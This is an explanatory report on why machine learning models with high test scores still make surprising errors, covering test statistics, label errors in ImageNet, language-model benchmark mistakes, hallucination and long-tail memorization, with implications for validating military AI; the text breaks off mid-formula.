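# Why machine learning models that pass their tests still make surprising errors, and what this means for validating military AI

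## How is a machine learning model trained and tested, and what are ideal conditions?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out rules. The resulting program, called a model, is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input such as an image and returns an output such as the name of the object in it. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early machine learning system, the perceptron, in 1957. The field took its present shape after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet far outperformed all earlier methods at naming the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Similar models now interpret medical scans, help to drive cars and detect vehicles in aerial imagery.

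Developers judge machine learning models mainly by testing them, and the results are often very good. But models with high scores still make mistakes that nobody foresaw and that a person would not make. Armed forces that want to deploy such models need to know what the test measures before they can decide how far to trust a good score.

### From examples to a model

Supervised learning, the form of training behind most image recognition, starts from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) give an example using images in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, a guide written largely for non-technical readers in the military. The input is one long list of the image's pixel values, and the label is 1 if some object is present and 0 if it is not.

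An engineer then picks a template, a family of functions flexible enough to capture the relation between input and label. A polynomial can fit curves that a straight line cannot, and a deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple computing units, can fit almost any shape. Setting the template's parameters to specific values produces a particular model.

Training supplies those values. It needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, explains that the loss for an object detector may count missed objects, objects given the wrong type, and objects placed wrongly in the scene. A learning algorithm computes the loss on the training examples, adjusts the parameters (there may be billions) to lower it,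 and repeats this until the fit is good enough, though the loss rarely reaches zero. The engineers then freeze the parameters and deploy the model. Most deployed models do not keep learning in use, according to Stadelmann and colleagues. Developers retrain them from time to time and release a new version, which needs its own test.

The same guide gives a toy example in which the training procedure fits a curve to eleven training points that lie roughly along a parabola. The curve matches the parabola well where the points are close together and accurate, though small measurement errors shift it slightly. Between two points that lie far apart, no data constrain the curve, so it strays from the parabola, and a more flexible function could zigzag wildly there. The model still returns a value in this gap, and nothing about the value distinguishes it from the model's other outputs.

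Language models are trained in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The input is a sequence of words, the label is the next word, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability. A second phase of training, on labelled examples or with rewards for good answers, then adapts the model to particular tasks. Because people can ask the finished model almost any question, it is much harder to say what population of inputs a test should represent.

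### The held-out test

A model's error on its training examples is a poor guide to its error on other examples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with a rule that makes predictions about students. The rule makes no mistakes on students in its training sample and does no better than a coin toss on new students. If at least half of the students it is later used on are new, its expected error is at least one quarter, even though its error on the training sample is zero.

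The remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces many of the principles to a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the practice standard in the late 1980s, after years of funding ambitious promises about translation and object recognition without a good way to measure progress.

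What the test yields is the empirical error. For a model f and n held-out examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂ is simply the fraction of test cases that the model gets wrong. What developers want to know is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

in which (X, Y) is a case picked at random from a distribution. A distribution, for present purposes, is a statement of how often each kind of case occurs in a given source of data. The expected error is the fraction of wrong answers over an endless supply of cases from that source.

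Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions that together allow one to read the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so no test image may also be used in training. The test cases must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers makes it likely that the empirical error is close to the expected error. The conditions can be relaxed somewhat. If a developer looks at the test score, adjusts the model and tests again, the test data become slightly less independent of the model. This usually widens the margin of error, and a larger test set is then needed to narrow it.

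Using the estimate to predict performance requires a further assumption, that future cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases. The textbook explains that this makes prediction possible because, for a rule chosen without seeing the sample, new and sampled cases are "exchangeable", meaning that either could have turned up in the other's place. But no amount of test data can establish the assumption, because it is a claim about where and when people will use the model. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems notes that real use violates the assumptions behind the statistical guarantees.

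Expected error is also an average, so a model with an expected error of 2 percent could make its mistakes evenly across all kinds of images or only on one kind.

### An invented example: the launcher detector

Suppose an army wants a model to tell missile launchers from other vehicles in drone images. Engineers gather labelled images, half showing launchers and half showing other vehicles. They randomly set aside 5,000 of each for testing and train the model on the rest. In the test, the model classifies 98 percent of each group correctly, so it misses 100 launchers and mistakes 100 other vehicles for launchers.

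Luck in the choice of test images gives that score a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The machine learning writer Raschka gives the standard formula for an interval around a test accuracy: accuracy ± z × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n), where n is the number of test images and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Here the square root is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.0014, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0027, so the interval runs from about 97.7 to 98.3 percent. For launchers alone, with 5,000 images, the margin is about 0.4 points.

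The interval means that if the army drew many fresh test sets from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on that source. The chance that the score from a second test set lands inside the first interval is lower, about 83 percent, because the second score has sampling error of its own. Lecture notes from Oberlin College put this chance at 95 percent, which is slightly too high.

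A margin of 0.3 points accounts only for chance in which images were drawn for the test. It would be just as narrow if every image came from one valley in one summer, and it would then give no information about the model's accuracy in snow. Such a difference between the test data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. The margin also gives little information about accuracy on a launcher variant that appears in three of the 10,000 images.

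The balance of classes in the test set also matters, because launchers are scarce on real roads. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher and the model still classifies 98 percent of each class correctly. Among 100,000 vehicles, it will flag 98 of the 100 launchers and 1,998 of the 99,900 other vehicles. Its overall accuracy is still 98 percent, but fewer than one in twenty of its alarms is correct.

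### Ideal conditions

A test score is most trustworthy under ideal conditions, meaning that the inputs are clean, the labels are correct, the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, and there is no adversary. Each condition rules out a known cause of failure.

Clean inputs are free of noise, such as a blurred frame or a smeared lens. Correct labels are free of mistakes. If an analyst tags a mobile crane as a launcher, for example, the error can distort training and can also make a right answer count as wrong in the test. A stable distribution has no new kinds of case, such as a launcher that entered service after the engineers collected their images. The National Academies committee says that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. It adds that coverage is hard to define, because an image has so many pixels that every image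 is far from every other.

Finally, ideal conditions exclude an opponent who alters the input to cause a mistake. In the committee's example, AlexNet correctly classifies a photograph of a school bus, but classifies it as an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice.

Field conditions are never ideal in this sense, but the idea is useful for the same reason as a control in an experiment. An error that persists when all four causes are absent must have some other cause.

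Ideal conditions do not require complete data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes sound data, in which every example is legitimate, from complete data, which sample all potential inputs. Careful work can make data sound, but data from a physical environment cannot be complete. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that even data that captured the quantity of interest perfectly could not include every possible event, because the possibilities are often unbounded. A model can therefore fully meet ideal conditions and still face inputs unlike any single example in its training set.

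### Errors, surprising errors and costly errors

An error is an output that differs from the right answer, and many errors are unsurprising. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection model that is right on 95 percent of images. Inspecting one large item may take 30 images, so if mistakes on different images are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. This high rate can be calculated in advance from the test score. Common sense also leads us to expect some errors, such as the invented detector missing a launcher under netting at dusk.

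A surprising error is one that neither the test score nor a person's sense of what is difficult would lead us to expect. The invented detector would make one if it labelled a launcher on an open road at noon as a bus, after finding harder ones all morning. In a real case from the same guide, a language model was given a riddle in which the surgeon was explicitly described as the boy's father, and was asked who the surgeon was to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was his mother. Versions of the riddle in which "mother" is the right answer are common on the web, and the model's training text contained many of them.

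Stadelmann and colleagues argue that such errors look nonsensical to people but are predictable from the statistical way the models work. That seems right about the general type of error, though it is easier to see afterwards. A tester still cannot use it to predict which plain question will produce the next error, so the error remains a surprise for the purposes of testing.

How much harm an error does is a separate matter and depends on what happens next. The National Academies committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. If the hypothetical detector mistakes a bus for a launcher, the army loses only a few seconds when an analyst dismisses the alarm, but people die if a strike follows. The test score counts one wrong answer in both cases. A foreseeable error can be disastrous, and a surprising one can be harmless, but planners can prepare for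 errors they foresee, for instance by adding a radar for bad light. They cannot do the same for errors they never thought of.

### Tests without a written specification

Engineers have tested conventional software for decades and trust some of it in aircraft. Their methods rely on a specification, a written account of what the program should do. Kroll and Berzins, who work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe two checks. Verification compares the real system's behaviour with the specification. Validation checks whether the specification captures what stakeholders want from the system. For example, a specification may require that landing gear not retract while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. A tester can try to retract the gear under that condition, and a programmer can trace any failure to a line of code.

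No such sentence exists for the launcher detector. Developers use machine learning when they cannot write down the rules, and nobody can define a launcher in terms of pixels. According to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. A tester can check whether the output for a given image matches its label. But for an image unlike any in the set, no document specifies what the model should do, beyond the general wish that it be right.

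The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a human auditor cannot judge whether a deep neural network is safe by reading its code, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of parameters whose values come from training.

This leaves mostly statistical evidence to rely on, and that evidence falls well short of what safety engineers are used to. The committee on safety-critical systems compares 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since engineers usually count failures per hour of operation and ImageNet counts them per image, but the gap is too large for the difference in units to explain. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so the surrounding system has to make up the difference.

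### Developmental and operational tests

Military testers use "test and evaluation" to mean gathering evidence about a system and judging it against stated criteria. The National Academies study for the Air Force describes its two traditional parts. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and contract terms. An operational test measures whether typical users can accomplish a mission with the system, under conditions as close as possible to combat.

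For aircraft, the Air Force has treated developmental and operational testing as distinct phases. A design that fails the developmental test goes back to the engineers, one that passes moves on to the operational test, and one that passes both goes to the field. This sequence assumes that the design has stopped changing by the time it moves to the next phase. The study concluded in 2023 that the sequence does not work for AI. According to the study, deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, so they will need repeated retraining, and each retrained version will need to be evaluated again.

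In the invented example, the score of 98 percent is a developmental result, based on the model's answers to 10,000 still images. In an operational test, ordinary analysts would use the detector on a live feed from drones flown by ordinary crews, while drivers on the ground tried to hide their vehicles. The test would measure how many launchers the unit found and how many buses it reported as launchers.

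## Which errors remain when the data are clean and the labels are right?

When a model's output differs from the label, either may be wrong, but the test counts the mismatch as a model error in both cases. To find out which errors would remain with clean data and correct labels, someone has to review the answers marked wrong one at a time. Researchers have done this for image classifiers and language models. They found that bad labels explain a large part of the apparent errors, more than half on some tests, but that the models also made plain mistakes that had nothing to do with the labels.

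### Every remaining mistake on ImageNet

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews every mistake that a leading image classifier of the time made on a large part of ImageNet. The classifier, ViT-3B, is a neural network with three billion parameters. Its output matched the official label on 89.5 percent of images, but that figure understates its accuracy, because ImageNet allows only one label per image and many photographs show several things. If the official label for a picture of a desk is "monitor", the answer "mouse" is counted as wrong even when a mouse is in plain view. The team therefore used about 20,000 images for which earlier researchers had listed all the acceptable labels they could find. On these the model scored 96.3 percent and made 676 apparent mistakes.

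The five authors served as the review panel, comparing each disputed image with others of the same class and sometimes searching the web. In one case the model had predicted "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there were the same make and had the same style of licence plate, and accepted the prediction. When panel members disagreed about a prediction that nobody had reviewed before, the minority argued its case before a final vote. The panel struck out 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44 percent, because the model was right, the image was unclear or the label was faulty. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the model's accuracy to 97.9 percent.

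In 64 percent of the 378 errors, the model confused two similar classes, such as a wall clock and a sundial. In another 14 percent, the object belonged to no ImageNet class and the model chose a similar one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. In a further 14 percent, the model seems to have relied on a spurious correlation between an object and its surroundings. For example, it reported a desktop computer in a picture that showed a desk, a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The remaining 8 percent involved unusual examples of a class, such as a stove that the model mistook for a hamper.

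The panel also rated the severity of each mistake, calling it major if a person who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. Of the 378 mistakes, 155 (about 41 percent) were major. In one of them, the model classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The ratings are the judgement of five people, who acknowledge that they are not experts on dog breeds or wildlife. Still, the major mistakes come close to what this report calls surprising errors, and they followed no clear pattern. Most pairs of confused classes occurred only once or twice, and the most common pairs five times, so studying the whole list would have done little to help a tester predict the next confusion.

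A more accurate model corrected many of these mistakes but also made new ones. The panel repeated the review with Greedy Soups, a slightly more accurate classifier, and found 249 real mistakes, of which 36 percent were major. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes, but it also gave 170 apparently wrong answers on images that ViT-3B had classified correctly. The panel's figures imply that at least 78 of those were real errors.

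The team built a small test set, ImageNet-M, from the 155 major mistakes. It contains the 68 images on which at least three of four differently trained models made a major mistake. ViT-3B got none of them right, by construction, and the other three models got 9, 19 and 24. A newer model that was not used to select the images got 42. These results show that models with quite different training can fail on the same easy picture, and that later models can fix many, but not all, of these failures. The set is too small and too carefully selected to measure how common such errors are.

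### Wrong labels in the test set

The year before, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had measured how common bad labels are in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a model to flag cases where it gave the official label a much lower probability than some other label. They showed each flagged case, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections, to five paid workers, and counted the official label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

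About half of the suspicious labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across the ten collections. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in a set of handwritten digits to about 10 percent in a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet it was nearly 6 percent, or 2,916 images. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the labels that the model had flagged.

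Wrong labels usually make a model look worse than it is, but they can also hide its errors. If the same people label the training and test data, they tend to make the same mistakes in both, and the model can learn those mistakes. In the invented launcher example, analysts might habitually tag one type of mobile crane as a launcher. A model that learned this mistake would be marked correct each time it called one of these cranes a launcher. Northcutt and colleagues found evidence of this effect in real data. On mislabelled images, larger networks agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. The effect was too small to change the ranking of models on the full test sets, but the researchers calculated that a modest increase in wrong labels would change it.

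### More recent vision models

The vision models and labels in these two studies are now several years old. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier minimum estimate. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed no object from any ImageNet class.

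The 28,685 images in which the annotators found exactly one class, and it matched the original label, are the most useful for studying the errors that remain when the labels are right. The best model in the comparison, a specialized classifier called EVA-02, was right on 96.9 percent of them and wrong on nearly 900. Some of these may be labelling errors, since two labellers can make the same mistake and the annotators were not specialists in subjects such as snakes, but labelling errors seem unlikely to account for most of them.

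GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026, classified only 80.9 percent of the same images correctly. It may still recognize objects as well as EVA-02 does. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training examples where one class ends and the next begins, whereas a general-purpose model has to work this out largely from the class names. Such a model might have the same difficulty with an army's own list of vehicle types.

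Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among the images on which the annotators had reached a decision, 61 percent had a wrong label, and another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 204 of the 1,892 images, or 11 percent, showed a single, correctly labelled object. That is about 0.4 percent of the full 50,000 images. Guo used AI coding agents to run the analysis and has not yet released the data, so the exact count needs checking.

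The group of hard images is larger if it includes those that a few classifiers got right. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to two independent relabellings, showed only the labelled class. A separate group of 36 models, many with very different training, averaged 44 percent on them. So there are ordinary photographs that most current classifiers get wrong, even though two teams have confirmed the labels.

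Anyone who wants to learn from a model's failures has to watch for bad labels, because they collect there. In the invented launcher test, the model's answers disagreed with the labels on 200 of 10,000 images. Analysts need to look at those 200 again before treating them as faults in the model. They should also recheck a sample of the other 9,800, since the model may have agreed with a wrong label. Guo's results suggest that this second check is worthwhile. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on part of a difficult benchmark, accepting only objects that the annotators had found in the picture. The model's accuracy rose by just one point, but 26 percent of its errors became right answers and 13 percent of its right answers became errors.

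### Language models on simple questions

Developers of language models tend to stop using a benchmark once the best models score about 95 percent on it, because they assume the remaining errors are mostly label noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks covering skills such as school arithmetic, reading comprehension and simple logic. They put each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as an arithmetic problem that had ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

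The assumption was partly right. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 on the 273 questions that remained, so bad questions had caused about three quarters of the errors. They had caused about half of the errors on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, but only a tenth on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

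After the cleaning, almost all of the 24 models still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. Average error rates across the text benchmarks ranged from 0.75 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 11 percent for the weakest model. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

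Two of the failures were systematic enough for the researchers to reproduce them with new questions. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time, while other models had no trouble with the same question. In the second failure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, it correctly calculated 737 and then added one, explaining that there can't be part of a bus. It did this more often when the right answer was close to being a prime number, and about 20 percent of the time when the answer was prime. A teacher wouldn't expect the factors of the answer to affect how hard the question is for a pupil.

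These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and more capable models generally made fewer errors, so current ones would probably do better. The researchers did not review questions for which every model gave the official answer, so some bad questions may remain in the cleaned sets. These would not create false errors, because the team checked each remaining error by hand.

### Invented answers

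A language model can also produce an answer when it has no basis for one, which researchers call a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text that the user supplied. An error that comes only from outdated training data is therefore not a hallucination. For example, a model whose training data end in 2023 may wrongly name the 2021 Olympics as the latest, but that answer is consistent with its training data.

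The main test used 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia articles, which nearly all language models are trained on. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, declined to answer 4 percent of the questions and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model declined 57 percent and got 27 percent of the rest wrong. Of every 100 questions, GPT-4o answered about 53 correctly and 43 incorrectly, while Llama answered about 32 correctly and 12 incorrectly. Which model is more reliable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

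Bad labels cannot explain error rates this high. The researchers checked a sample of their official answers and found 97 percent of them correct, and the program that graded the responses was right about 96 percent of the time. The questions were often obscure, and most people could not have answered them either, but a person would not normally make up a specific name or date.

The HalluLens benchmark also includes questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal whose name combines parts of real species names. A 2026 commentary on War on the Rocks, a website about defence and security, cites HalluLens for the claim that "frontier" models invent answers to such questions up to 94 percent of the time. The thirteen models in HalluLens date from 2024, and none was near the frontier by 2026, so the figure is good evidence that the problem exists but a poor guide to how common it is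 now.

### Different answers to the same question

An image classifier with frozen parameters normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A single test run cannot reveal this inconsistency. If a model fails a certain question one time in ten, a tester who asks it once will probably get a correct answer and record that the model can answer it.

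Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this kind of consistency for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The tester runs each task several times and records the share of successes, p. The consistency score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five give (0.6)² = 0.36, so the measure penalizes even occasional failures heavily. Because a model that fails every time also gets full marks, the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

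The researchers combined this score with others, including one for how well an agent handles rephrased instructions, and applied them to 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose considerably in that time, but overall reliability rose only a little.

Newer models are still inconsistent on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports five runs per task on software engineering problems in code that the models had not seen before. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks but on all five runs for only 15 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but on all five runs for only 9. Most runs of both models earned substantial partial credit, so a run without full marks was not necessarily useless. These tasks are also much harder than the arithmetic in the cleaned benchmarks, so the figures do not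 show how often current models slip on easy questions. But distribution shift cannot explain why one attempt at a task succeeded and another fell short, because the task was the same on every run.

A programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best would get more from Claude Opus 5.5, but an analyst who has to act on the first answer would be better off with GPT-6 Astra.

### Do people make the same errors?

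Planners could foresee more of a model's errors if people found the same cases difficult. Comparisons of overall accuracy do not settle whether they do. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their two models with the best of several trained human labellers on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| | All images | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
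| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both models did better than the person overall, but only because of their results on organisms, where the task is often to tell one dog breed from another. The person did slightly better on objects, although with so few images the difference could easily be chance. Most human errors therefore seem to come from a lack of specialist knowledge. The models had that knowledge and still made mistakes that could be avoided without it, such as the one on the jigsaw puzzle.

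A more direct approach is to check whether people and models get the same images wrong. Suppose that two observers each classify 90 percent of images correctly and that their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81 percent of images and both be wrong on 1 percent, so their results will match on 82 percent by chance alone. Error consistency measures how far the actual match exceeds this:

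κ = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a value of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images. In the example, an observed match of 91 percent would give κ = 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this idea to people and to convolutional networks, the type of network that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, using a simplified version of ImageNet with 16 classes. According to a summary by Vasudevan and colleagues, the networks' errors were remarkably consistent with each other but only slightly more consistent with human errors than chance would predict. The experiment is several years old and covers one type of network, so results may differ for current models. However, the examples from language models also suggest that models and people make different errors, since people do not lose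 track of a division because the answer is prime.

A military analyst who actually looks at the image has a fair chance of catching a model's error if it is one that a person would not have made. A second model is a weaker check if it tends to fail on the same images as the first.

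## Why does training on good data leave errors behind?

Training can leave errors in a model even when every label is right and every future case comes from the same source as the training data. This is partly because training minimizes average error, and rare cases contribute little to the average. A model also needs enough examples of a kind of case to learn to handle it reliably, and in most collections of images or text, many kinds occur only once or twice. Language models have the same difficulty with rare facts, and the usual way of scoring these models makes it worse by rewarding guesses.

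### Rare cases in an average

Training lowers the average loss, so a rare case has little influence on the result. Suppose the engineers of the hypothetical launcher detector have 100,000 training images, 30 of which show an unusual launcher variant. With the loss that most classifiers use, the loss on each image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. If p is only 0.10 on each of the 30 images, each has a loss of 2.30, and together they add 30 × 2.30 / 100,000 = 0.0007 to the average. Suppose p is 0.98 on the other 99,970 images, for a loss of 0.0202 each. Raising p to 0.981 on those images would lower the average loss by 0.0010. A tiny improvement on ordinary vehicles therefore lowers the average loss more than completely fixing the failure on the variant.

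The test score would hardly change either. If the test set contains three images of the variant, a model that misses all three loses 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, about a tenth of the margin of error.

The trade-off matters only if the model cannot improve on both groups at once, and a large network often can. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep networks typically fit 95 to 100 percent of their training examples, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80 percent of test examples right. A large network would therefore probably learn all 30 images eventually. A smaller model, such as one compressed to run on a drone's own processor, has less capacity to fit them, and Feldman cites experiments in which such limits reduced accuracy most on the least common groups. But even a network that fits all 30 images may be wrong on a new image of the same variant.

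### Gaps between examples

The toy curve that Stadelmann and colleagues fitted to eleven points went astray in the gap between the eighth and the ninth. Some of their points contained small measurement errors, but perfect data would not have closed the gap. Take three exact points on the parabola y = x², at x = 0, 1 and 4, and consider the function

g(x) = x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 4)

The added term is zero at all three points, so g passes through them whatever the value of c. The training loss is therefore zero for every c, and the data provide no basis for choosing one. At x = 2.5, in the wide gap, the true value is 6.25, but g gives 0.63 if c = 1 and 11.88 if c = −1. With c = 1, the error is 5.63 there but only 0.88 at x = 0.5, in the narrow gap.

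Because the data don't determine c, its value depends on the assumptions that engineers build in when they choose a template and a learning procedure. Stadelmann and colleagues call these assumptions the inductive bias. An engineer who knows that the curve is a parabola can choose a template without the extra term and recover the right curve from three points. Nobody has an equivalent formula for launchers, so training produces one of many functions that fit the training images about equally well but may differ on other images, a problem known as underspecification.

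Such gaps remain even when the training data has the same distribution as the images the model processes in use. Suppose one image in 5,000 shows a launcher chained to a railway wagon in both cases. A training set of 100,000 images will include only about 20 such scenes, and these have to cover every angle, background and kind of light.

### Kinds of case that occur once

More data would fill some gaps, but Feldman's theory explains why many would remain. He treats each class as a mixture of smaller groups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. Large collections of images and text have a long tail, meaning that a few groups are very common and many are rare. In Zipf's distribution, the standard mathematical version of this pattern, the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent,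 and so on.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their group, and many groups do not appear at all. About 17 percent of new cases come from these missing groups. If there are ten equally common labels, and nothing learned about one group helps with another, even the best possible learning algorithm can only guess on those cases and will be wrong nine times in ten. That gives an error rate of about 15 percent on all new cases (0.17 × 0.9 = 0.15), even though every label is correct and new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

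The theory also gives the price of ignoring examples that occur once:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in the training data. In the example it is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. A group seen once may turn up about once in every n cases, which makes it worth learning, or be so rare that it will hardly ever return. The learning algorithm cannot tell which from a single example, so it does best to memorize examples of both kinds. By "memorize", Feldman means that the model gets the example right after training on it but probably would not after training only on the other examples. Failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate.

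Memorizing is the best policy available, but it makes the model's answer for a whole group depend on one example. If that example is mislabeled, the model is likely to repeat the mistake across the group. With 30 examples, one bad label would do much less damage because the others would outweigh it.

Experiments support the theory. In later work, Feldman and Zhang found memorized examples in ImageNet and other collections, and accuracy fell significantly when they removed those examples from training. Feldman also points to privacy-preserving training methods, which prevent memorization by limiting how much any one example can influence the model. On a collection of house numbers, a model trained this way reached 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.8 percent for the same model trained normally. In related experiments on other image collections, the examples that only the privately trained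 models got wrong were mostly outliers or unusual members of their class.

The 15 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast for real classifiers. Real groups resemble each other, so a model trained on thousands of trucks will usually recognize a truck of an unfamiliar make. Feldman extends the theory to groups of similar cases, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

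### False statements from error-free text

It is less obvious why a language model would make false statements if its training text contained none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The proof concerns the base model, which is the model after the first phase of training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text.

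They start by turning the problem of generating answers into one of classifying them. Divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Next, build a test in which half of the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a response as valid if it gives the response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

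err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, errᵢᵢᵥ (for "is it valid") is the fraction of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce responses above the threshold.

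The inequality holds because both kinds of classification mistake correspond to errors in what the model generates. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects valid responses, the model gives them too little probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing share must go to errors, apart from what the two correction terms allow for.

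Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday is missing from the training text, which normally answers such questions with a date. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the whole valid half of the test, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 1/2. With two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and δ equal to zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

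The inequality would be of little use if δ were large, but ordinary training tends to keep δ small. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all responses above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so training is not finished. Kalai and colleagues cite a test in which the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

To estimate how many facts a model is bound to get wrong, they count the facts that occur once. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the fraction of a sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. (In Feldman's example, both figures are about 17 percent.) For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

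err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

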